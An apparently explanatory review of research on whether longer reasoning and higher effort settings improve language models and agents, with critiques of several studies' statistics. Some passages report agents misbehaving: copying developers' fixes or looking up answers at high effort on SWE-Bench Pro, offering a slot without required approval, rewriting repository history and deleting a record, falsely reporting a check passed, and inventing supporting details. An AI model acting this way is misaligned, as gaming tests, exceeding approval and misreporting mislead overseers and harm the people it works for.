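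Claude Opus 4 became less accurate in both conditions as its reasoning grew. It was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning, and to about 80% with Python distractors in the controlled condition. Claude models also declined when the prompt said they need not use the whole budget, so the instruction to use every token was not the cause. In its written reasoning, the model tended to look for a use for every detail in the question.

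DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop in the paper, from 70% to 30% with five distractors. The drop appeared only in the natural condition, so it doesn't show that a larger budget would have caused it.

Other models stayed level or improved. With mathematical distractors, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were almost always right at every reasoning length in the controlled condition, though o3 also wrote less than Opus 4 or R1. Two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, did better with a little reasoning than with none, then levelled off. With Python distractors, o3 improved as it reasoned more but remained less accurate than Opus 4, while R1 and QwQ-32B hardly changed.

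o3 was weaker when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. One question said that in a room of n people there was a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, and asked how many rooms there were. Adding distractors raised o3's accuracy. The researchers suspect that they made the birthday paradox harder to recognise, so the model was less likely to apply the standard solution to it.

The third task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, but with more reasoning Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding 8 or 16 worked examples to the prompt removed this effect in almost every model.

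Gema and colleagues gave all nine models 200 "zebra" logic puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives where and owns what. In the natural condition, every model was less accurate in its longer answers. In the controlled condition, the three Claude models and o3-mini were more accurate overall with larger budgets, although Opus 4's accuracy dipped partway. Most of the other models showed no clear trend. For the Claude models and o3-mini, sorting answers by length would have wrongly suggested that more reasoning reduced accuracy.

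On four standard arithmetic test sets, including GSM-8K, accuracy stayed high as the models reasoned for longer. One set, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to word problems, so irrelevant information alone was not enough to cause the decline. The researchers designed most of their own tasks to expose particular weaknesses. Their results show that such declines occur in large models, but not how often users would encounter them.

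*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural condition on other sets of tasks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two sets and more accurate on two others. With misleading passages added, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every set. This study also sorted answers by length, so it doesn't show that length caused the errors.

### Counting answers that flip

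A model can lose some right answers while gaining others, and the average score doesn't show this. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tried to measure both. They used budget forcing to test two 32-billion-parameter models at every multiple of 500 tokens up to 16,000. At each step they recorded the change in accuracy and how many answers had flipped from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

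The main test used 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The score of a version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to −0.4 points for this drop and concludes that it is real.

These figures don't fit the experiment as described. The researchers say they sampled at temperature 0, which means the model always picks its most likely next token and normally gives one fixed answer per problem. With 60 problems, accuracy can then change only in steps of 1.67 points, so a fall of 0.9 points would be about half a problem. The model could score 55.0% or 56.7%, but not 55.8%. None of the 14 AIME accuracies the paper gives for the two models matches a whole number of problems.

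The confidence interval has the same difficulty. The researchers built it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 60 problems from the original 60, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the change each time. Each recalculated change must also be a multiple of 1.67 points. If the model had lost one problem and gained none, the interval would run from about −5 points to 0. The published interval is one point wide, which is less than the change from a single problem. Averaging repeated runs or smoothing the curve could produce such numbers, but the paper describes neither.

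The flip counts are inconsistent too:

| Counting from this budget up to 16,000 tokens | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 142 | 31 |
| 7,000 | 55 | 60 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 |

The paper defines the first row to include every flip in the rows below it, so it can't have fewer right-to-wrong flips than they do. The last row should be empty, because the researchers tested no budget above 16,000. The first row also implies that the model ended with 142 − 31 = 111 more correct answers than it started with, but the set has only 60 problems. The paper reports an average loss of 0.3 points per 500 tokens between 12,000 and 16,000, which would total 2.4 points over eight steps, not 0.9.

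Zhou and colleagues found a larger drop on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000. The drop is about five questions, and four of the seven accuracies reported for GPQA Diamond don't correspond to a whole number of questions. To check that budget forcing hadn't caused the drop, they showed that naturally longer answers were also less accurate, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of question difficulty.

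The gains from additional reasoning shrink over the first 8,000 tokens, as in other studies. The decline in performance after 12,000 tokens needs a new analysis of the raw answers before anyone relies on it. The most useful part of the paper may be its analysis of 80 cases in which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 cases, the model reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, its reasoning became repetitive or unfocused.

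### Questions that depend on recall

Reasoning helps less when the model doesn't know the answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models three sets of factual questions without access to search. For most models, more reasoning had no consistent effect on accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy almost didn't change. On FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, GPT-5 gained three to five points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort.

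Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers, because it made some models less likely to say "I don't know", which most of the prompts allowed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5's share of wrong answers rose by nine percentage points. The share for the open model gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one example, the model first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details until it was "fairly sure". Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with longer reasoning, mostly because it declined more questions.

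Whether this counts as a decline depends on the scoring. Suppose that at low effort a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves 40 unanswered. At high effort it gets 41 right and 45 wrong, and leaves 14 unanswered. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, the score drops from 20 to −4.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. When a model reasons without tools, everything it writes comes from the question, its fixed parameters and chance, so writing more can't add information about the birthday that the parameters don't hold. This limits the model's accuracy, but it may start well below the limit. Reasoning can still help it retrieve or combine facts it has stored, and the researchers note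 that turning reasoning on can beat leaving it off.

### Where scores level off in mathematics and science

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy against compute for 19 open models. Accuracy levelled off early on GSM-8K and MATH-500, where capable models already answer most questions correctly, and much later on AIME and GPQA. Because most points on these plots are different models rather than one model using different amounts of compute, the plots show roughly how much compute each question set needs but not when a particular model should stop.

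*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, found similar variation between tasks. It tested nine models on eight sets of problems, including mathematics, route planning and scheduling. Reasoning models did better on all eight, but their advantage shrank as the problems got harder. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though their accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. Every model's coverage still rose when it made several attempts.

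Models can also differ in how well they use long reasoning. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared the short and long answers of eight open models to AIME and GPQA questions. On easy questions, all eight were more accurate in their short answers. On hard ones, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long answers and 22% of its short ones, while DeepSeek R1 was right in 48% of its long answers and 61% of its short ones. The researchers suggest that the models' reinforcement learning methods explain the contrast, but the models differ in many other ways. Comparing answers by length also doesn't show whether a larger token budget would have helped or hurt.

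The same paper reports that performance always rises with compute if one uses the best method at each budget. Individual methods can still get worse with more compute, since one can switch to a different method when that happens. In these experiments, beam search, which develops several partial answers in parallel, often did worse as it kept more of them.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured the accuracy of six models throughout their reasoning and found larger losses. Final accuracy was between 5.6 and 13.4 points below its peak. The average loss was 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 17.0 on GPQA. Most later steps didn't change accuracy, and those that did lowered it more often than they raised it.

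These losses probably overstate what a user could recover by stopping earlier. The researchers used the answer key to find the peak, which a user can't do. The highest of several noisy measurements is also usually a little too high, so a small gap would appear even if true accuracy were flat.

### When extra samples stop helping

Voting among separate attempts avoids errors that build up along one line of reasoning, but it also has limits. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote is right 73% of the time with nine attempts and 85% with 25. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 27% and 15% of the time. On a test split equally between these two kinds of question, accuracy would stay at 50% however many attempts the model made, because the gains on one half would cancel the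 losses on the other.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tested four open models on seven question sets, with up to 128 attempts per question. They chose the final answer by majority vote, with a reward model, or with a perfect checker, which gave 84 combinations of model, question set and selection method. With more attempts, accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. The answers to many questions stayed right or wrong throughout, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

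For each combination, the researchers found the number of attempts that gave the highest accuracy over the whole set and the number that was best for each question. In 79 of the 84 combinations, the average question needed fewer attempts than the whole set did, and in 78 it needed less than half as many. The number for the whole set was higher because a few questions kept improving with more attempts. A question the model always got wrong counts as needing one attempt, so part of the apparent waste is on questions the model would not solve with any number of attempts. The researchers then trained a predictor to set the number of attempts before the model started. This kept accuracy within about two points while cutting waiting time and memory use by more than half.

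### Why the results disagree

Two of these studies tested models on GSM-8K. Ghosal and colleagues saw accuracy decline steeply, while Gema and colleagues saw it hold up. The first study used much smaller models, but the methods also differed. Ghosal and colleagues made a model that normally stopped at 385 tokens continue to about 41 times that length, whereas Gema and colleagues asked their models to reason for longer and let them decide what to write.

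*ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, stopped Qwen3-1.7B at different points in its reasoning on MATH-500 and asked for an answer, without adding "Wait". Accuracy rose from 74.2% at 1,000 tokens to 90.0% at 16,000, and was 90.2% when the model could use up to 32,000 and stop on its own. This model is about as small as the one whose accuracy fell in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, so small size alone doesn't make long reasoning harmful. However, the two models were trained differently, so the difference in method may not fully explain the difference in results.

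Several heavily compressed copies of the same model did become less accurate with longer reasoning. One rose from 33.6% at 1,000 tokens to 36.6% at 4,000, then fell to 28.8% at 16,000, where it solved 39 fewer problems than at its peak. The problems and stopping points were the same as for the full model, so damage from compression must have caused the decline.

One explanation is that errors accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues in which breaking a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances for error, so accuracy is highest at an intermediate number of steps. Their theory predicts that more capable models do best with shorter reasoning. The compressed copies don't fit that prediction, since several peaked much earlier than the full model. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the errors to limits on how much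 of the preceding text a model can attend to at once.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) re-examined s1, the model whose makers introduced budget forcing. It found that the rising performance curve came mainly, and perhaps entirely, from cutting the reasoning short at small budgets. Adding "Wait" to force longer reasoning often left the answer unchanged or made the model alternate between answers. *Budget Internalization* (November 2026) reported a similar result for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. After the model was trained to work within a fixed budget, adding "Wait" made it use more tokens but did not restore the gains from longer reasoning.

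| Experiment | What made the reasoning longer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Repeated "Wait" in small models | Rise, then a steep fall |
| Gema and colleagues, controlled | A requested budget or effort level | Fall on some misleading tasks, none on standard arithmetic |
| Gema and colleagues, natural | Nothing; they sorted answers by length | More falls, but no test of cause |
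| Zhou and colleagues | Budget forcing | Shrinking gains; the reported fall is unreliable |
| Zhao and colleagues | Effort, thinking budgets or "Wait" | Mostly flat accuracy on recall |
| *ThinkBit* | A later stopping point | Rise to a plateau; fall in several damaged copies |

Newer models mostly still improve when they reason longer in the way their developers intended. *GIM* (2026) tested models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 families on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. Going from low to high effort raised Claude 4.6 Opus by 0.92 on the test's logit scale, enough to lift a 50% chance of success to roughly 72%. Averaged across models, going from medium to high added 0.26 for logical reasoning but only about half as much for world knowledge, in line with what Zhao and colleagues found. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's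 own figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Raising the model's effort from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Both results compare only a few effort settings, so they would not reveal a decline beyond the highest one tested.

Few studies have directly repeated the misleading questions on these newer models, so it is unclear whether they still make the same mistakes as Claude Opus 4. The evidence is also limited because Ghosal, Gema and Zhou and their colleagues all stopped at around 16,000 tokens of reasoning per question, less than 0.2% of the ten million tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed on some tasks.

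## Experiments on agents with larger budgets and higher effort settings

An agent can use extra tokens to read files, run programs and recover from errors, which a model answering a single question can't do. Its runs are also far longer. An agent processes its earlier steps again each time it acts, so a run can use millions of tokens even if the model writes only a small part of them.

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broad controlled test of such budgets in June 2026. Their main experiment covered three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all using the same agent software and prompts on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with verdicts on its submissions and five without. The six models completed almost 24,000 runs in total. The researchers added earlier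 AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, where every run had verdicts, bringing the total to 12 models. The newest is from April 2026, so today's leading models may behave differently.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Token limit per run | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 86 | 10 million | Unit tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million | Unit tests |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million | A program that checks the answer |
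| HealthBench, hard subset | 100 | 10 million | GPT-4o-mini, using physicians' criteria |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million | GPT-4o-mini, using the reference answer |
| Capture-the-flag (break into a system and find a hidden string) | 71 | 50 million | Whether the agent found the string |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network) | 1 | 100 million | Progress through 32 steps |

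The agents had a command line and Python for the programming and mathematics tasks, but no tools on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam. A run could include up to 999 submissions. After each one, the model received a standard prompt to either refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. The experiment varied the length of the run while keeping every model at a high effort setting.

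### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers estimated the token budget at which evaluations usually stop, to see what those evaluations miss. FrontierMath, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam have published token limits. TerminalBench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, so the researchers checked how many tokens their own runs had used when those limits would have applied. The gains below are averages over the six models, in percentage points. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming the score rises steadily on a logarithmic scale.

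| Benchmark | Usual budget | Limit in the study | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column suggests that TerminalBench scores could still rise substantially with a larger budget, although McFadyen and colleagues group it with SWE-Bench Pro as a benchmark with little left to gain. TerminalBench gained little because the budget rose by only 37%. At the same rate of improvement, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, not far below the gain for FrontierMath.

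Their plateau rule also separates the two. Under this rule, a curve has levelled off if the score rises at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget over the last doubling. All six models were still improving faster than that on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without verdicts, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and five million tokens, and Opus 4.6 was still improving at the limit.

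One or two late successes can change whether the rule counts a model as having levelled off, because the threshold is only 0.3 points over a doubling and each curve for a benchmark with 100 tasks is based on 500 runs. This may be why SWE-Bench Pro shows no clear pattern by developer or model age. On FrontierMath, each curve is based on 60 runs, so a single late success adds 1.7 points, and a model counts as having levelled off only if no additional run succeeded in the last doubling.

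Models can plateau for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, two of the five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, stopped improving after completing most of the steps.

The paper reports average gains of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, so some models must have gained far more than others.

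### Why the institute's blog gives a larger figure

In a blog post about the same research, AISI reports that increasing the token budget from one million to ten million raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on these benchmarks, but from larger starting budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, the paper's range starts at 16 million tokens, above the blog's entire range. On TerminalBench, the two ranges overlap only between 7.3 and ten million. The two accounts can both be right if most of the improvement comes in the first several million tokens.

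The blog doesn't specify whether the 25% increase is relative or in percentage points. The models solved about 66% of the TerminalBench tasks at ten million tokens, so they would have solved about 53% at one million if the increase is relative, or about 41% if it is in percentage points.

The blog's starting point is closer to ordinary practice for most TerminalBench tasks. The benchmark's time limits range from ten minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. The paper's figure of 7.3 million tokens is a run's usage after 3.3 hours, which only the longest tasks are allowed. For the shortest limits, the paper estimates 932,000 tokens, so the study's limit is roughly ten times that.

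Part of the paper's 11.9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from a starting budget that is smaller than the usual one. The published limit of 64,000 tokens counts only the tokens a model writes, while the paper's curves count every token it processes, including its history. An agent that answers several times therefore reaches 64,000 total tokens before it has written that many.

### What repeated submissions add

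The curves use each run's best submission, so they can't fall, and they can rise simply because the model gets more tries. Extra tries make a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam without verdicts, about 24% of first submissions were correct, but about 33% of runs included at least one correct submission. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were about 53% and 66%.

When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-verdict runs by their first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro. That exception can be true only for the last submission, because their counts put the first submission 12.7 points below the best one. Their conclusions about long and parallel runs were the same under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that picked one answer from several recovered much of the lost accuracy on some benchmarks.

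Although the models were allowed 999 submissions, they made 90% of their gain from resubmitting within the first three or four on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. They needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, they needed five with verdicts and 14 without.

An AI judge graded two of the benchmarks, and if it was lenient, a model that submitted many answers could have had a wrong one accepted. To check, the researchers had two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, regrade a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original judge had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 right ones. These errors would slightly lower the score, so they can't explain the gains.

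The HealthBench grades are much less reliable. In about a third of cases, the original judge's scores differed from those of the stronger judges by more than 0.2 on a scale that mostly runs from zero to one. These errors were split almost evenly between too high and too low. They can inflate the best score from several attempts, because one score that is too high is enough to raise it, even if they cancel out in an average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue. If each attempt has a 17% chance of a score that is at least 0.2 too high, and the errors are independent, ten attempts include at least one such error 84% of the time. The errors cluster on particular tasks, so the true figure is lower, but the HealthBench gains from repeated attempts are still uncertain.

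FrontierMath has reliable grading but only 12 tasks, so the average gain of 11.7 points from raising the budget from one to ten million tokens amounts to 1.4 more problems solved. The problems are public, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. These results are too limited for a precise estimate, but the gain appears both with verdicts (11.9 points) and without (11.4).

### One long run or ten shorter ones

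At the largest budget, ten short runs had higher average coverage than one long run on all five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, for which this advantage was described earlier. The gap was largest on HealthBench, at 28.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at 2.8 points. On TerminalBench, coverage was 65.7% with one long run and 72.0% with ten short runs.

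Ten runs outperform one only if each is long enough to make progress on the task. On HealthBench, where an answer takes a few hundred words, ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 23,000 tokens. The crossover came between five and ten million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, or at least 2.3 million per run. With less than that, an agent might spend its whole budget reading the code and have nothing left for the repair.

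Newer models tended to gain less from ten runs. On TerminalBench, Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one, as did the three newest models on FrontierMath. Newer models probably gain less because they are better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, so they lose less by continuing a single run. FrontierMath's 12 tasks are too few to establish the trend on their own, but the direction was the same on all five benchmarks.

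Because these figures measure coverage, mistakes in choosing an answer could cancel the smaller gains. On SWE-Bench Pro, choosing a wrong patch from the ten on 4% of the tasks that at least one run had solved would erase the 2.8-point advantage.

### Why newer models gain more from large budgets

A higher score at a large budget can mean that a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects by comparing model generations task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it, which excludes most lucky successes. Their analysis covered six benchmarks and left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models reached more tasks on all six. They also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, and used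 fewer tokens on every benchmark except FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

A test with a small token budget can miss much of the progress between model generations. AISI measures cybersecurity ability by the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and four hours with 50 million. For the strongest models at the time, the same increase in budget raised it from roughly two hours to 14. Across the past year's models, estimated progress was about 60% faster at the larger budget.

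This is partly because long tasks need more tokens, whichever model attempts them. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When an evaluator sets one limit for every task, models run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. AISI also reports that newer models, despite their advantage, do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

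### Higher effort and lost tasks

A larger token limit lets an agent run longer, while a higher effort setting can change what it does from the first step. An early study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, using each benchmark's own scoring method. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

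The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because accuracy was unchanged in some of those 21 runs. Even if it had fallen in all 21, the count would be compatible with effort making no difference, since 36 coin tosses come up heads at least 21 times about one time in five. The comparison is also mainly of historical interest now, because the settings were modest by current standards. "High" effort for the Claude models meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues allowed for each call.

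In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in October 2026 on AIME and GPQA questions, graded with answer keys, and on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, graded with the benchmarks' tests. Higher effort usually raised the total score, but models failed some tasks at high effort that they had solved at low effort. On TerminalBench, all eight models lost tasks this way between their lowest and highest settings. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "xhigh", it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

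Each model attempted each agent task only once per setting, so chance alone would produce many such losses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the McNemar test on the 13 changed tasks gives a p-value of 0.58. When Sun and colleagues ran another software benchmark four times at each setting, they found losses about as often as chance would produce them. They therefore don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. Their result shows that one success at low effort does not guarantee success at a higher setting.

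On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest setting to $1.24 at the highest. The average number of model calls almost doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and each call processed a longer history. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, which made the runs without reasoning about 4.6 times as expensive.

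Sun and colleagues also tested a policy of starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the first answer fails a correctness check. It matched or beat fixed top effort for every model and benchmark. This is expected, because the policy gets two chances to succeed and fixed top effort gets one, so a fairer comparison would give both two attempts. The savings are more informative. Including retries, the policy cut median cost by 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. However, it needs a reliable check. When models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did no better overall than choosing at random.

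### When higher effort finds the answer instead of solving the task

Sun and colleagues corrected SWE-Bench Pro because the original version includes each project's history, which can contain the developers' own fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh". Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort may therefore have come from the model searching more persistently for the answer.

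After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's solve rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower on the corrected version at their highest effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at "xhigh", compared with 9.1% at low effort, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues describe no similar correction to SWE-Bench Pro, so some of the patches in their study of larger token budgets could be copies of the original fix. A copied fix passes the tests, and an agent has more time to find the original fix in a longer run.

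### Effort on work with other people

The largest recent gains are on a benchmark of office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated organisations for a working day. AI models play the agent's colleagues, each with their own goals and authority. The tasks are technically easy, but the agent has to work out whose approval it needs and what it may promise or share. To pass a task, it must meet every written requirement, such as telling a team about a change or keeping a colleague's secret.

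An AI judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided whether the agent had met each requirement. Human reviewers who did not know its verdicts agreed with it 93.1% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Over 150 complete runs, it disagreed with the reviewers' final decisions eight times, each time passing a run that they had failed. The pass rates may therefore be slightly too high.

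The researchers ran nine models three times on each of 100 tasks at a lower and a higher effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 26.3 percentage points between "low" and "max", and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 13.5. The other seven gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, and none of these gains was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Because all nine models improved, at least some of the seven smaller gains are probably real.

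The cost of a gain varied widely. Higher effort raised the cost per run from $0.33 to $2.55 for Opus 5.5, from $0.43 to $2.28 for Astra, and from $1.05 to $7.54 for Claude Fable 5.2, whose gain of 8.7 points was uncertain. Astra at low effort used an average of six reasoning tokens per run and had a pass rate of 55.1%, compared with 47.0% for Opus 5.5 at "max", so paying for a higher setting is not always better than switching models.

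Higher effort cut failures to take a required action by 30%, but cut failures to refrain from a prohibited action by only 10%. In one task, the agent acts as a television programming director who has to move an advertiser's show and must not offer a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. Astra at "max" effort met every requirement in one run, but offered the slot without approval in the other two. In one of those two runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

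In November 2026, Wu, Pappu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. In each of their 240 tasks, a scripted teammate creates a problem, for instance by withholding a fact or pressing for a bad deal. A program checks the final result, and AI judges only choose which of the teammate's prepared lines comes next. Raising effort from the default to "high" improved the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points, at up to 4.8 times the cost, and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7 points.

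With more reasoning, the models got better at noticing what others needed, gaining an average of 8.4 points on tasks that required initiative and 6.9 on tasks with an upset colleague. They also gave in more often during conflicts. Opus 5.5 yielded to a pushy teammate in 90% of runs at the default setting and 96% at high effort. This looks worse under the benchmark's scoring, which gives higher scores for firmness, than it does when measured by the value of the deals. The deals that models accepted after yielding were still worth 93% of the best possible total for the two sides.

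Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.7 points lower on initiative at high effort because it wrote more but used its tools less. It read less of the shared workspace, and in every failed run it didn't mention the problem it was supposed to notice. An agent's reasoning can take the place of actions that would have given it the missing information.

### An experiment on building statistical models

Most of these benchmarks measure whether an agent passed. In open-ended work such as data analysis, what matters is the quality of the result, which an agent can keep improving until its budget runs out. He et al. designed an experiment for such work in July 2026. They gave two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, records of 209 people playing a word game in which they could share letters with their neighbours. The agents had to build a model that either predicted each player's next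 action or simulated a whole game.

The experiment crossed three effort levels with the agent, the task, the measure the agent had to optimise, the amount of training data, and the set of games held back for scoring. This gave 144 runs, 140 of which produced valid results. A fixed program scored each model on games the agent had never seen, so the agent couldn't raise its score by fitting the model to those games. The researchers also recorded cost, time and the complexity of the work, because a higher effort setting might change these along with the score.

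The crossed design makes it possible to compare effort levels on the same held-out games with the same amount of data. However, each combination of agent, task and measure has only six runs at each effort level, and no configuration ran twice. The design can estimate an average effect of effort, but it can't easily distinguish random variation from an effect that appears only with, say, less training data. Repeating each configuration would fix this but would require several times as many runs.

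### When more compute helps an agent

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. This fits the steep gains on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tasks, and the flat curve on HealthBench, where the agent can't find out whether its advice is good. Humanity's Last Exam fits less well, because the models had no tools there and still gained 8.3 points from larger budgets without verdicts, though some of that gain may come from the low starting budget.

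An analysis of agent transcripts by Kapoor and colleagues also supports the idea that checking helps. On three benchmarks, agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and tasks that are easy to verify may also be easier to solve. Sun and colleagues found that agents checked more at higher effort even when the result was the same. On TerminalBench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

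Checking helps only if it covers what the grader will test. In one TerminalBench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed that check in the official test. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a code repository. At maximum effort, it ran more checks but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. It failed the task, which it had passed at lower effort.

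Outside feedback can help when an agent can't check its own work. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, verdicts on submitted answers clearly raised eventual success on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three main benchmarks. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, agents could already learn a good deal by running code. On HealthBench, the feedback gave the number of points earned but not which criteria the answer had missed, so the model had little information for improving it. Verdicts didn't reduce the number of submissions that successful runs needed, but seem to have helped mainly by showing the model that it should keep looking.

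Agents can score higher by searching more, without reasoning better. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names, so the agents had to try each one to learn what it did. The grader accepted only an exact match with the correct solution. In some tests, the researchers swapped some of the tools' names between tasks. An agent that remembered the old names could have worked out the new ones by following the chain of swaps, but the agents mostly tried tools one after another. Higher reasoning settings completed more tasks because they allowed more trial and error, but they used many more tokens. That strategy works when there are few possibilities and wrong attempts do little harm, unlike in the television task, where a single wrong attempt was enough to fail.

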